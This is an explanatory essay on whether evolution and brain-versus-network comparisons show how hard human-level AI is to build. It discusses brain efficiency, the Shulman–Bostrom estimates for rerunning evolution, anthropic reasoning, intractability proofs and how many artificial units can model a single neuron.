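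Brains also differ from person to person. Bostrom and Sandberg cite a correlation of about 0.33 between brain size and cognitive ability, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Fox describes a 2009 brain-imaging study in which people whose brain areas communicated through fewer intermediaries tended to have higher IQs. The commenter who called us dumb cited John von Neumann, the mathematician who outlined the modern computer, whose brain, they said, was far more productive than most without using much more energy. Cannell denied that von Neumann showed this, and a person's output also depends on education and colleagues. But if some brains do noticeably better on about the same amount of energy, the typical brain isn't as good as a brain can be, whether or not von Neumann was ten times as clever as other people.

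Finally, much of what people can do depends on culture. Writing has existed for only a few thousand years, and algebra and computer programming for even less, so natural selection has had almost no time to adapt brains to them. Our species is at least 200,000 years old, and its early members had brains much like ours, but they could not have reviewed a paper for *Nature* or written working code, two of Carlsmith's examples of human-level tasks. People can do these things now because earlier generations worked out the methods and wrote them down. Evolution gave us brains that could learn such tasks, but the long refinement cited in the argument from evolution was not refinement at the tasks themselves.

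### Two models of how human brains grew

Researchers still disagree about why human brains became so large. Most explanations assume that being cleverer helped our ancestors find food, deal with one another or learn from their elders. In *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, González-Forero (2024) used a mathematical model to show that brains could have grown without any direct selection for brain size or cleverness.

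The model follows a population of females. Each female divides the energy available for growth among her brain, her ovarian follicles (the sacs in which eggs mature) and the rest of her body. Her genes set this division separately for each tenth of a year of her life, and random mutations change it. Some of the brain's energy goes into learning and remembering skills that help her get food. She may have to find food alone, with a partner or in competition with others. González-Forero used measurements to set how much energy brain tissue needs.

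In the simulation that leads to *Homo sapiens*, the adult brain grows from about 0.6 to 1.3 kilograms, close to the average for women today. This happens only if the females face a challenging environment mostly on their own and learning stays useful even for those who already have many skills. In real life, culture might have kept learning useful by giving skilled people more to learn.

The surprise comes from what selection acts on. In the model, every female has the same chance of surviving from one age to the next, and her fertility depends only on her number of mature follicles. A larger brain therefore has no direct effect on her reproductive success. It evolves because mutations that enlarge the brain also tend to increase the number of follicles later in life. For a brain at a given age, the equation works roughly like this:

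change in brain size = (genetic link between brain size and follicles) × (selection for follicles), summed over all ages

If the genetic link is zero, the brain doesn't evolve at all.

In the model, skills bring in food, which provides the energy for follicles, so a brain can still indirectly help its owner reproduce. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, call the human brain a "by-product" in the model, but add that a by-product can be useful. They also explain that this result follows from the model's assumptions. There would be direct selection for cleverness if cleverer females were less likely to die.

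The model's fit with the fossils is uneven. Its *Homo sapiens* grows at about the right pace, but its Neanderthals reach their full brain size much too early, and the brain of its *Homo habilis*, an early relative of ours, swings between 400 grams and almost 1,000 before settling down. González-Forero himself says that the model gives only a possible explanation of why our brain size evolved. It is most useful here as a counterexample, showing that a large, capable brain can evolve without selection acting directly on how capable it is. By the end of the simulation, slightly smaller brains would be better for reproduction overall, yet they don't evolve.

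*Extraordinary intelligence and the care of infants* (Piantadosi and Kidd, 2016) proposes a model in which selection favours intelligence directly and the pressure reinforces itself. Large-brained babies have to be born early, while their heads still fit through the birth canal. Babies born early are more helpless, so their parents need to be more intelligent to keep them alive. More intelligent parents have larger brains, which their babies inherit, so the babies have to be born even earlier.

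Piantadosi and Kidd gave each individual a head size, an age at birth and a level of intelligence, and made mutations that enlarge the head usually raise intelligence as well. A baby's chance of surviving birth falls steeply if the radius of its head exceeds about 5.5 centimetres. Its chance of then surviving to adulthood is

e^(−γM/I)

where M is the time it needs to mature, I is its parents' intelligence and γ is a number that sets how dangerous childhood is. Doubling the parents' intelligence halves the rate at which children die. The two researchers simulated populations of 1,000 for 100 generations from many starting points. Populations with small brains and late births tended towards even smaller brains and later births. In populations that began with large enough brains and early enough births, the cycle took over and brains kept growing.

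Piantadosi and Kidd also looked at real primates. Across 23 groups of closely related species, not including humans, those that weaned their young later scored higher on a combined measure of intelligence. After they accounted for weaning age, most other factors, including overall brain size, added little. Their theory predicts this, though clever species might wean their young later for another reason, such as having more to teach them. They stress that the theory is tentative and that its results depend on the numbers they chose. It also doesn't explain what brought our ancestors to the point where the cycle could start.

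If they are right, selection for intelligence was strong, which supports the argument from evolution more than González-Forero's result does. But selection favoured whatever intelligence kept babies alive, and they suggest that many of our other mental abilities could be side effects of this. A runaway process can also change a trait greatly without producing the best possible design. It continues until something else limits it, in this case partly the width of the pelvis, which is not a limit AI developers face.

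### How people can improve on an evolved design

Bostrom and Sandberg argued that anyone who proposes to improve the human body should be able to explain why, if the change would be such an improvement, we haven't already evolved that way. They called this the evolutionary optimality challenge, and Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) returned to it in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*. The original chapter gives three kinds of good answer.

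The trade-offs that shaped the brain have since changed. Our ancestors lived by hunting and gathering, and they needed to notice a movement at the edge of their vision because it might be a predator. Someone studying for an exam would do better to ignore it. Plentiful food has made it easier to meet the brain's high energy needs, and caesarean sections have made a large head at birth less dangerous. The trade-offs for AI are more different still. A data centre can draw millions of times as much power as a brain, and its size isn't limited by a skull or by childbirth.

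Another possible answer is that our goals differ from reproductive success. Contraception is an improvement for many people because it prevents what selection favours. Greater mathematical ability might be valuable to us even if it never helped anyone have more children. Bostrom and Sandberg imagine a mediocre technician who could never design a BMW but could turn one into a crude device for collecting rainwater. The technician can make the car better for this purpose because BMW's engineers designed it for a different one. Developers who want a machine to prove theorems or write software also want something that natural selection never favoured directly.

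The last answer is that evolution could not have made some improvements. Living cells can't make diamond teeth or a titanium skeleton, and they were very unlikely ever to produce fast silicon chips, however useful these might have been. An evolving species can also get stuck with a design that any small change would make worse, even though a large change would make it better. And some improvements would take more generations than there have been so far. Bostrom and Sandberg advise caution with this kind of answer, because living things often do with primitive means what engineers still can't do with the latest technology.

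These answers only partly apply to AI. Bostrom and Sandberg were thinking mostly of small changes to a body that already works, and they point out that putting new wheels on a car is much easier than designing one. AI developers are designing a whole system. Because our goals and materials differ from evolution's, a machine could surpass the brain at the things we care about without its builders being better designers than evolution in every respect, but this doesn't show that today's builders know how to make such a machine.

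### If the brain is highly refined, is AI far behind?

Even if the brain is close to the best that evolution could have made from neurons, with 20 watts of power and a head small enough to pass through a human pelvis, the argument from evolution still needs the unstated assumption that a cruder design can't come near the abilities of a highly refined one.

Long refinement does not always produce a highly advanced design. Good mechanical watches reflect centuries of refinement, yet they typically gain or lose a few seconds a day. A cheap quartz watch has far fewer moving parts and usually keeps better time. Refinement brings a design closer to its own limit, but a different design may have a much higher limit or reach the same performance more easily. Similarly, Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy points out that the way to perform a task with the least computing power need not resemble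 the brain's way.

Most of the evidence that evolution refined the brain concerns energy, and saving energy makes a system more capable only if energy is what limits it. A cyclist travels much farther than a lorry on the same amount of energy, but the lorry can carry far more. If an AI system can write a good proof, using a thousand times as much energy as a mathematician doesn't make it less capable, though it does make it more expensive, which may limit how many people can use it.

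Knowing how refined the brain is doesn't help much in judging how close AI is to human-level intelligence. Few people have made stronger claims for the brain's efficiency than Cannell, yet he didn't think it put AI far behind. He wrote in 2022 that if we knew the brain's remaining secrets, we could train a brain-sized network in about a month, on about 1,000 graphics processors (the chips that run most AI), for about $1 million. He reasoned that a brain so close to the physical limits can't be performing vastly more computation than existing chips. Someone who expects human-level AI to take a century could accept everything he wrote about energy and still think the remaining secrets will take a century to discover. They would disagree about how hard those secrets are to find. The efficiency of synapses has little bearing on that, though how hard it was for evolution to find intelligence might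 have more.

The argument would be stronger if its supporters could name a refinement that people's reasoning depends on and for which artificial networks have no substitute. Without such an example, all we know is that AI is the cruder design, which doesn't tell us how well it performs. Quartz watches and sundials are both cruder than a fine mechanical watch, but only the quartz watch keeps better time. We have to test AI's abilities directly, just as we would check a watch against an accurate clock.

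## Does evolution's success show how hard intelligence is to build?

Evolution has no foresight and no understanding of brains, yet it produced human intelligence. In 1976 Hans Moravec took this as a reason for "great confidence" that engineers would soon do the same. He compared AI with flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown was possible long before people managed it. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers argued more formally that if a mechanical, non-miraculous process like evolution can produce human intelligence, then we can probably produce human-level AI before long. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, still describes this as a common argument.

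Moravec and Chalmers conclude that people can find a design for an intelligent machine, as evolution did. This is a stronger claim than saying that such a machine is possible.

### Two versions of the argument

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, separated two versions. They call one the argument from problem difficulty:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
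2. If so, producing it was not very hard for evolution.
3. If it was not very hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before long.
5. Therefore engineers will produce human-level AI before long.

Shulman and Bostrom regard the first premise as well established and are willing to grant the fourth. The third depends on how engineers compare with evolution. Shulman's *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* treats evolution as an upper bound on difficulty. Random mutation only explores designs close to existing ones, whereas people can plan and use theory, so a problem that evolution solved should usually take people less effort. Fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission were all easier for people than for evolution.

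But people don't have the same advantage over evolution on every problem, so confidence that AI researchers will outdo it needs evidence from outside the argument. And someone who was confident enough in the researchers' ingenuity wouldn't need evolution to conclude that human-level AI is coming.

The other version, the argument from evolutionary algorithms, asks for less ingenuity. A genetic algorithm is a program that generates many candidate solutions, tests them, and makes altered copies of the best ones, over and over. The argument keeps the first two premises and continues:

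3. Before long, computers will be fast enough to repeat, on a human timescale, all the searching that natural selection did.
4. Therefore genetic algorithms will produce human-level AI before long.

### The cost of rerunning evolution

Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computing power this would take. They left out the evolution of cells and metabolism, which AI developers don't have to reinvent because computers run on electricity. That leaves nervous systems, which are less than a billion years old.

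The estimate of the total number of neurons in animals starts with insects, of which about 10^19 are alive at any time. If each had 100,000 neurons, like a fruit fly, there would be 10^24 insect neurons. This is generous, because most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand neurons each. Multiplying by ten to cover all other animals gives 10^25 neurons. People barely affect the total, since before farming there were fewer than ten million of them, with fewer than 10^18 neurons in total.

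To fit a billion years into one year, the simulation has to run a billion times faster than life. The computing power it needs is therefore

10^25 neurons × 10^9 × FLOP/s per neuron

and the last number depends on how much detail the simulation includes.

| Type of simulation | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for a one-year rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons treated as units | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 |
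| Very simple neurons | 1,000 | 10^37 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley equations | 1.2 million | 10^40 |
| Neurons divided into many compartments | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 |

Shulman and Bostrom estimate that simulating evolution would take 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s, although their own inputs put the low end nearer 10^34. The fastest computer of the time, Japan's K computer, managed 10^16. Ordinary computers were taking about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful, and at that pace computing power would grow by a factor of about 10^15 in a century. A successor to the K computer would then reach 10^31 FLOP/s, a thousandth of the roughly 10^34 needed for the least demanding simulation in the table.

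However, a rerun of evolution wouldn't have to be as wasteful as the original. Much of natural selection acted on things other than intelligence, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. Where it gets stuck, an engineer could use a series of gradually harder intelligence tests to guide the search past the obstacle. Testing whether a simulated animal is clever might take far less computation than simulating all its neurons for its whole life.

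A sceptic might reply that general intelligence evolves only in a world as rich as ours. A programmer would have to simulate that world, and simulating every particle would be infeasible. Robots could learn in the real world instead, but only at the speed of real life, so repeating the important stages of evolution might take millions of years. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that an environment that copies nature so closely is the best one for evolving intelligence. An artificial environment could reward abstract reasoning directly, without also rewarding fast reflexes and sharp eyesight.

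Shulman and Bostrom think the reduction in required computing power could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and they find no good basis for choosing between these. Narrowing the range would require knowing how much of the selection in evolution was for intelligence, and how simple a test could be and still identify the more intelligent candidates. Taking 25 orders of magnitude off the low end of the table leaves 10^9 FLOP/s, less than an ordinary phone can do. Taking 5 off the high end leaves 10^39, or 10^23 times the speed of the K computer. They doubt that the reduction would be large enough to make the argument from evolutionary algorithms work.

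AI developers have mostly used methods other than simulated evolution. *10 quick takes about AGI*, a forum post, argues that training fairly uniform networks to predict text was enough to find weak versions of the algorithms behind abstract reasoning. If that is right, the computation needed to rerun evolution is at most an upper limit on the computation needed to find intelligence. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra later used a similar figure in this way. Even as an upper limit, the figure assumes that evolution on one planet is usually enough to produce intelligence, and if Earth was extraordinarily lucky, most reruns would fail.

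### Why observers always find that intelligence evolved

Both versions of the argument need the premise that producing human intelligence was not very hard for evolution. Shulman and Bostrom point out a problem with inferring this from the fact that evolution did it here. Whether human-level intelligence develops on most planets with life or on only one such planet in 10^1000, every civilisation that evolves will find that evolution produced its ancestors. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only certain outcomes leave anyone to observe them.

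Shulman compares intelligence with sonar, which bats and dolphins use to find their way by echoes. We could exist without sonar, so if it were extremely hard to evolve, we probably wouldn't see it on Earth. Its presence is therefore evidence that it isn't extremely hard to evolve. Intelligence doesn't give us the same evidence, because we couldn't exist without it and so would find it here however hard it was to evolve.

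Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the two leading approaches with a thought experiment in which God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, and if it lands tails, a thousand. Each person is in a numbered room. You are one of these people, and you learn that your room is one of the first ten. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

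Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers in some group, called the reference class. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) points out that this doesn't require an actual random draw. Before you learn your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. After heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but after tails, only 1% of people are. So learning that your room is one of the first ten makes heads 100 times as likely as tails, giving heads a probability of 100/101.

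The self-indication assumption (SIA) adds that, because you exist, you should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. Tails creates 100 times as many people, so before you learn your room number, you should think tails 100 times as likely as heads. Learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms cancels this out, so you should then think heads and tails equally likely.

If the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, SSA implies that our having evolved gives no reason to think intelligence is easy to evolve, because all such beings come from planets where it evolved, however rare those planets are. SIA implies that our having evolved is very strong evidence that intelligence is easy to evolve. If it is easy, there should be 10^1000 times as many planets with observers like us as there would be if it is hard, so SIA multiplies the odds in favour of the easy case by 10^1000.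 Even if all the other evidence favoured the hard case by a trillion trillion to one, someone who accepts SIA should be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that the hard case is false.

We arrived late in our planet's history and we see no aliens. Both facts would be surprising if civilisations arose quickly everywhere, so even under SIA they count against intelligence evolving very easily. SIA still strongly supports the premise.

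The problem with SIA is that it lets us settle a question about biology with hardly any biological evidence. It also implies that if there is any chance that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us, we should be certain that it does. Many people will take this as a reason to reject SIA. Without it, the argument has to rely on details of evolution that a selection effect can't explain.

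### Crows, octopuses and locks

A selection effect guarantees that our ancestors became intelligent, but not that any other animals did. Our last common ancestor with octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. Our ancestors separated from those of crows about 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty, without training, bent a wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line split from ours about 100 million years ago, also use tools.

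Biologists call this convergent evolution. Evolution got from a simple nervous system to a crow's level of intelligence several times, which is evidence that doing so wasn't extraordinarily hard. But Shulman and Bostrom note that these animals' brains could work in a way that can't be extended to human-level intelligence, just as a chess program can beat any person at chess without being a step towards a program that can write novels.

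The animals and humans could also have benefited from the same luck. They all inherited neurons from a common ancestor, and perhaps a hidden feature that made its nervous system unusually easy to improve. Something similar happened with eyes, which evolved separately in many lines of animals but all use opsins, light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had.

Crows also don't show how hard it was for evolution to get from abilities like theirs to ours. No other species has reached human-level intelligence. That may be because this step is very hard, or because the first species to reach that level takes over the planet and prevents others from following.

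The timing of human evolution gives a second kind of evidence. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and, by the estimates Shulman and Bostrom used, will stay habitable for about another billion, so people appeared roughly four-fifths of the way through. The physicist Brandon Carter saw this as a sign that intelligence is rare. If intelligence usually took much less time to evolve, we would expect to have appeared earlier. But even if it usually took much longer than a planet stays habitable, the few civilisations that did evolve would all have done so in time. There is no reason for the typical time to be close to a star's lifetime, so Carter thought it was probably far longer.

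The same timing limits how many very unlikely steps there can have been. The economist Robin Hanson imagined people who each have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and considered only those who succeed. Even a lock that might take a million years on average opens after roughly a quarter of an hour in the successful attempts, much like the other hard locks. The hard locks open at times spread through the hour, and the time left at the end is about as long as the gaps between them.

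For evolution, a hard step is one that would usually take longer than the planet's whole habitable period. In the simplest model, the chance of completing n hard steps within a time t is proportional to t^n. Among planets where intelligence evolves in time, the share where it evolves in the first four-fifths of the habitable period is therefore

0.8^n

which is 80% for one hard step, 21% for seven and about 1% for twenty. Our arrival with a fifth of the time left is thus evidence against a long series of hard steps. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (2024) adds that if complex life has a longer future than people thought, there were probably fewer hard steps still.

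Since the few hard steps were probably spread over billions of years, more than one is unlikely to have occurred in the roughly six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. The earlier steps may not matter to AI developers. The origin of life, for example, might have been extremely improbable, but building a computer doesn't require repeating it. However, the model limits only the number of hard steps, not their difficulty, so a single step between apes and people could have been improbable enough to make human-level intelligence extremely rare.

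Shulman and Bostrom conclude that selection effects don't "cripple" the evolutionary argument. This seems right, though without SIA the support is moderate. The evidence from other animals makes it less likely that brains evolved by a fluke. But that evidence is weakest for the abilities that distinguish people from crows, which include most of those in the definition of human-level AI.

### The claim that learning intelligence is intractable

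In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue on mathematical grounds that no method can find a program with human-like behaviour from data in a realistic amount of time. They accept that such a program is possible and that human thought is a form of computation.

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, with perfect data about what people do in different situations and any learning method she likes, including ones nobody has invented. She has to find a program, no longer than a given length, that behaves in a human-like way slightly more often than chance. More precisely, for a situation s, let B_s be the set of behaviours that people might show and B the set of all possible behaviours. Her program A must satisfy

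Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε

where the fraction is the success rate of random guessing and ε is a small margin. She doesn't even have to succeed every time, as long as her chance of success isn't negligible.

Van Rooij and her colleagues claim that this task is intractable, meaning that the time it takes grows explosively as the situations become more complex. For a description of n = 100 symbols, a task that takes n² steps needs 10,000 steps, while one that takes 2^n steps needs about 10^30.

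The proof relies on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver receives example inputs labelled 0 or 1 and must decide which of two things is true, given a promise that one of them is. Either some short, efficient program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing at random. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed that this problem is intractable, given standard assumptions. But if Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could run it on the examples and test the resulting program on new ones. If the program beat chance, she would know that a perfect program exists, and if it kept failing, she would know that none does. She could then solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which Hirahara's result rules out, so her fast learning method can't exist.

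Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI systems built in the next few decades are astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind. They call the ones that seem human-like "decoys". On this view, better test results don't show that AI is approaching human level, because the errors will multiply as situations become more complex.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the proof. The proof requires a method that can learn from any data an efficient process could generate, including data scrambled by a cryptographic code so that nobody can find the pattern. Human behaviour is one particular source of data, and it has a great deal of structure. For instance, people's chess moves follow the rules of chess. A method might therefore learn human behaviour well and fail completely on scrambled data.

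Guerzhoy shows how much the gap matters by replacing "human behaviour" in the proof with "recognising the pictures in ImageNet", a collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that no program can feasibly learn to recognise these pictures, but neural networks learned to do so in 2012. It would also show that no program can learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

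Someone might try to repair the proof by arguing that people can follow complicated procedures with pen and paper, including encryption, so some of their behaviour might be as hard to learn as scrambled data. Guerzhoy replies that the task may become much easier if the data include the steps people wrote down. If the data leave out a secret key, nobody should expect a machine to guess it, and its failure would reveal nothing interesting about intelligence. A repaired proof would also have to account for the way some learning methods suit some kinds of data especially well, as certain networks suit images. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has shown human behaviour to be unlearnable, and doesn't claim to have shown that it can be learned.

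### Would the proof rule out evolution too?

If producing human-level intelligence is intractable, it is puzzling that it exists. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, considers this puzzle for human-level language. The Earth is a physical system that produced creatures with language. If no physical process can do so efficiently, then either the Earth was exponentially lucky and a selection effect hides this from us, or P = NP. P = NP would mean that a computer can quickly find a solution to any problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Most computer scientists doubt this, but nobody has disproved it. If P = NP, arguments from intractability lose their basis, because problems that seem intractable would be tractable.

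Guerzhoy thinks that anyone forced to choose should believe that P = NP rather than that evolution was exponentially lucky. But Shulman and Bostrom's hard case describes this kind of luck, and under the self-sampling assumption (SSA) our existence is no evidence against it. Someone who believes that intelligence is intractable could therefore accept that the Earth was lucky. The evidence from crows and octopuses would then count against them only for abilities short of human language.

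Some of the same researchers had already examined theories on which people can think quickly because evolution gave them suitable shortcuts (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2020, *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*). They argued that these theories only shift the difficulty to evolution, since how evolution could find the shortcuts still has to be explained.

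The 2024 proof doesn't strictly apply to evolution, because evolution never had to match a given set of human behaviour. Creatures only had to leave descendants. AI developers don't have to match human behaviour either, because human-level AI only has to do the work as well as people do. So even a repaired proof would limit how well machines can learn to imitate people, not how well they can do people's tasks.

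### How soon is "before long"?

Shulman tentatively concluded that if few hard steps separate other animals from people, human-level AI might come soon after AI reaches the level of a mouse or a chimpanzee. But it is difficult to say when AI has reached a chimpanzee's level. Language models learned to write fluent essays, which no chimpanzee can do, without first mastering what chimpanzees do well.

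Evolution's success doesn't show when engineers will build human-level AI. The claim that they will do so "before long" rests on a premise about how fast engineers solve problems that aren't extremely difficult, and the history of life provides no evidence about that. In ancient Greece, birds were as good a proof that flight was possible as they were in 1900, three years before the Wright brothers' first powered flight. Similarly, evolution's success supported Moravec's argument in 1976 about as well as it supports such arguments today. AI has changed enormously in that time, so this unchanged evidence can't be used to measure AI's progress.

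## Can neurons, connections and computing power be matched one for one?

The evidence for the argument from size changes every year as developers build larger networks and faster chips. If network size or chip speed measured intelligence, anyone could use it to track AI catching up with the brain.

Neuron counts are the weakest of the three comparisons. An African elephant has about 250 billion neurons, three times as many as a person. The cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement, holds nearly all of the elephant's neurons and about four-fifths of ours. An animal's neuron count therefore mostly reflects how many neurons are in its cerebellum. Connections and computing power look more promising because they seem more closely related to what a brain or a network can learn and work out.

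### Parameters and synapses

Most people who compare the sizes of AI networks and brains match parameters with synapses, because a network or a brain probably stores most of what it has learned in the strengths of its connections. The simplest simulations of a brain represent each synapse by a single number.

If parameters are matched to synapses, AI is well behind the brain. Kimi K2, a language model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, and the brain has 100 to 1,000 times as many synapses. But parameter counts don't reliably show which of two language models is more capable, so they are unlikely to show how a language model compares with a person. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, and much smaller models now outperform it because developers have learned to train them better.

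Parameters and synapses also hold different amounts of information. Developers usually store a parameter in 16 bits, enough to distinguish about 65,000 values. Studies that Carlsmith collected suggest that a synapse's strength holds from a quarter of a bit to about five bits, and some synapses may have only two distinguishable strengths. The gap may matter less than it seems, since many networks still work well after engineers round their parameters to 8 bits or even 4.

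Synapses do things that parameters don't. The effect of a spike rises and fades over milliseconds, so two spikes can make a neuron fire if they arrive together but not if they arrive further apart. Neuroscientists still disagree about how often this exact timing matters and how often only the average firing rate does. Neurons also release substances, such as nitric oxide, that spread through the surrounding tissue and can affect whole groups of cells, an effect that no single weight can represent. Brains also grow new synapses and lose old ones, while most artificial networks keep the same layout and change only their weights.

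Artificial networks can use one parameter in many places. A network that detects edges in a picture might use a filter of nine weights, covering three by three pixels. It applies the same filter at every position, so in a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, nine parameters are used for about 450,000 connections. The brain needs separate synapses for each part of the visual field. Language models likewise apply the same weights to every token in a text. One parameter can therefore sometimes replace thousands of synapses, but it might take many parameters to describe everything that one synapse does. Nobody has found a fixed number of parameters that is equivalent to one synapse, and there may not be one.

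### What a person can do in a tenth of a second

Sutskever's related argument counts steps instead of connections. Artificial networks usually arrange their units in layers, and each layer works on the results of the one before. Sutskever presented the argument in a talk in 2014 and wrote it down a few weeks later in *A Brief Overview of Deep Learning*, a guest post on a blog:

1. A neuron fires at most about 100 times per second.
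2. So in a tenth of a second, the brain has time for only about ten steps in a row, although a huge number of neurons can take part in each step.
3. A network with ten layers also carries out ten steps in a row.
4. Therefore a large network with ten layers can do anything that a person can do in a tenth of a second.

People can recognise a face or an object in that time. Sutskever told Beyer (2015), in *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries*, that the argument was old and that he had seen it in a paper from the early 1980s. The argument had encouraged him and Alex Krizhevsky to train a large network to recognise images. In 2012 their network won a well-known contest, which persuaded many other researchers to take up neural networks.

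The conclusion depends on the hidden premise that an artificial unit can do at least as much in one step as a real neuron. Sutskever admitted in his post that real neurons might be much more powerful than artificial ones, or much less, and called his conclusion a plausible hypothesis rather than a scientific fact. He returned to the argument in 2024 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. A commentator in *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) called the argument "extraordinarily dubious" because it still treated the two kinds of neuron as equivalent.

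The figure of ten is less of a problem. Some neurons can fire several hundred times per second, which would allow a few dozen steps, but the argument would then require a few dozen layers. Developers soon went beyond ten layers. By August 2015 Sutskever was describing image networks with 25 or more, and ResNet-152 has 152. A suitable ten-layer network may still exist, since extra layers might help mainly by making good weights easier to find.

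Even if its premise is true, the tenth-of-a-second argument shows only that some setting of the weights would work. Sutskever treated finding that setting as a separate problem. The argument also covers only quick tasks. A person can recognise a referee in a tenth of a second but can't review a paper in that time. Language models get around this limit by running through all their layers again for every token and building on the tokens they have already written. A model with 60 layers that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning passes through 600,000 layers in a row, but the argument doesn't show how good the result will be.

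### How many artificial units make one neuron?

In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2020), Beniaguev, Segev and London of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem tested something close to the hidden premise that biological and artificial neurons can be matched one for one. They sent random spikes to the synapses of a detailed computer simulation of one neuron from a rat's cortex, and recorded its voltage and output spikes millisecond by millisecond. Then they trained artificial networks to predict this output from the same input.

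The researchers first imitated a textbook neuron, which only adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold, using a single artificial unit. Ordinary networks failed to imitate the realistic neuron. The researchers succeeded only with a network designed to find patterns over time, which had seven layers of 128 units each. When they compared a millisecond in which the neuron fired with one in which it didn't, this network gave the first a higher score about 99% of the time. It also accounted for 94.6% of the variation in the neuron's voltage.

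The journal version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives a range of five to eight layers for an artificial network that models one neuron. *In the Spotlight*, from the researchers' own institute, ELSC, puts the total at about 600 to 900 simple artificial units for one neuron.

Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors. They let in more current when the surrounding membrane is already excited, so neighbouring synapses can strengthen one another's effects. When Beniaguev and his colleagues removed these receptors from the simulation, a network with a single layer between input and output could imitate the neuron. Human neurons may be more complex than the rat's. According to *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, networks of the same size predict human neurons less accurately, partly because human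 dendrites are larger and branch more.

If modeling each neuron takes about seven layers, Sutskever's ten steps become 70 layers, and each layer would need far more units than he supposed. Seventy layers is not unusual for a network today. The amount of computation is a larger problem. Carlsmith calculated that running the seven-layer network for one neuron takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s, so a whole brain of 10^11 neurons would need 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

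Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, suspected that the earlier network was so large because its design was poorly suited to the task. They designed an artificial neuron with a small set of internal memories that fade at different speeds, much as voltages and chemical concentrations do in a real cell. A version with about 8,000 parameters predicted the same simulated neuron's spikes as accurately as the earlier network had with about 10 million.

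If each of the 8,000 parameters takes part in one multiplication and one addition every millisecond, the computation required is about 1.6 × 10^7 FLOP/s per neuron, or roughly 10^18 FLOP/s for the whole brain. That is about a thousandth of the earlier figure for the same neuron, so the size of the first network depended partly on its design and not only on the neuron it modelled.

The number of layers needed to model a neuron also depends on what the network has to predict. According to *Dendrites and Efficiency*, a review of research on dendrites, two researchers found in 2003 that two layers were enough to predict how often a neuron fires on average. The networks with more layers had to predict the timing of individual spikes.

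More recent experiments make a fixed exchange rate even less plausible. *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons* (Spieler, Martius and Levina, 2026) describes networks built from these more complex units, some of them trained to predict the next character in Wikipedia articles. Each network had the same number of parameters, divided differently, from many simple units to a few elaborate ones. Units of medium complexity worked best. With four times as many parameters, the best network had 1,024 units with 25 memories each, up from 512 units with 15 each. Designers can therefore trade the number of units against their complexity, and two systems with very different numbers of units may perform equally well.

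### Does a machine need to copy neurons in full?

These experiments measure how hard it is to predict a neuron, which may differ greatly from how much the neuron contributes. Carlsmith's example is a hurricane, which may take a supercomputer to predict but can't do a supercomputer's work. Beniaguev and his colleagues suggested a good test, which is to teach a real neuron a task that a seven-layer network can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Carlsmith, was very sceptical that a single neuron could do it.

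Some circuits use complicated cells to do fairly simple jobs. A neuron that helps locusts avoid collisions seems to use the electrical behaviour of its dendrites to multiply and take logarithms, which a chip can do directly. About 30 neurons produce the rhythms that move the stomach muscles of crabs and their relatives. Researchers simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of part of this circuit and found that very different synapse strengths could produce much the same rhythm. A machine could presumably produce that rhythm without imitating any of the neurons. However, Eve Marder, an expert on this circuit, told Carlsmith that its biological details help the animal change smoothly from one rhythm to another, and most computer models can't do that.

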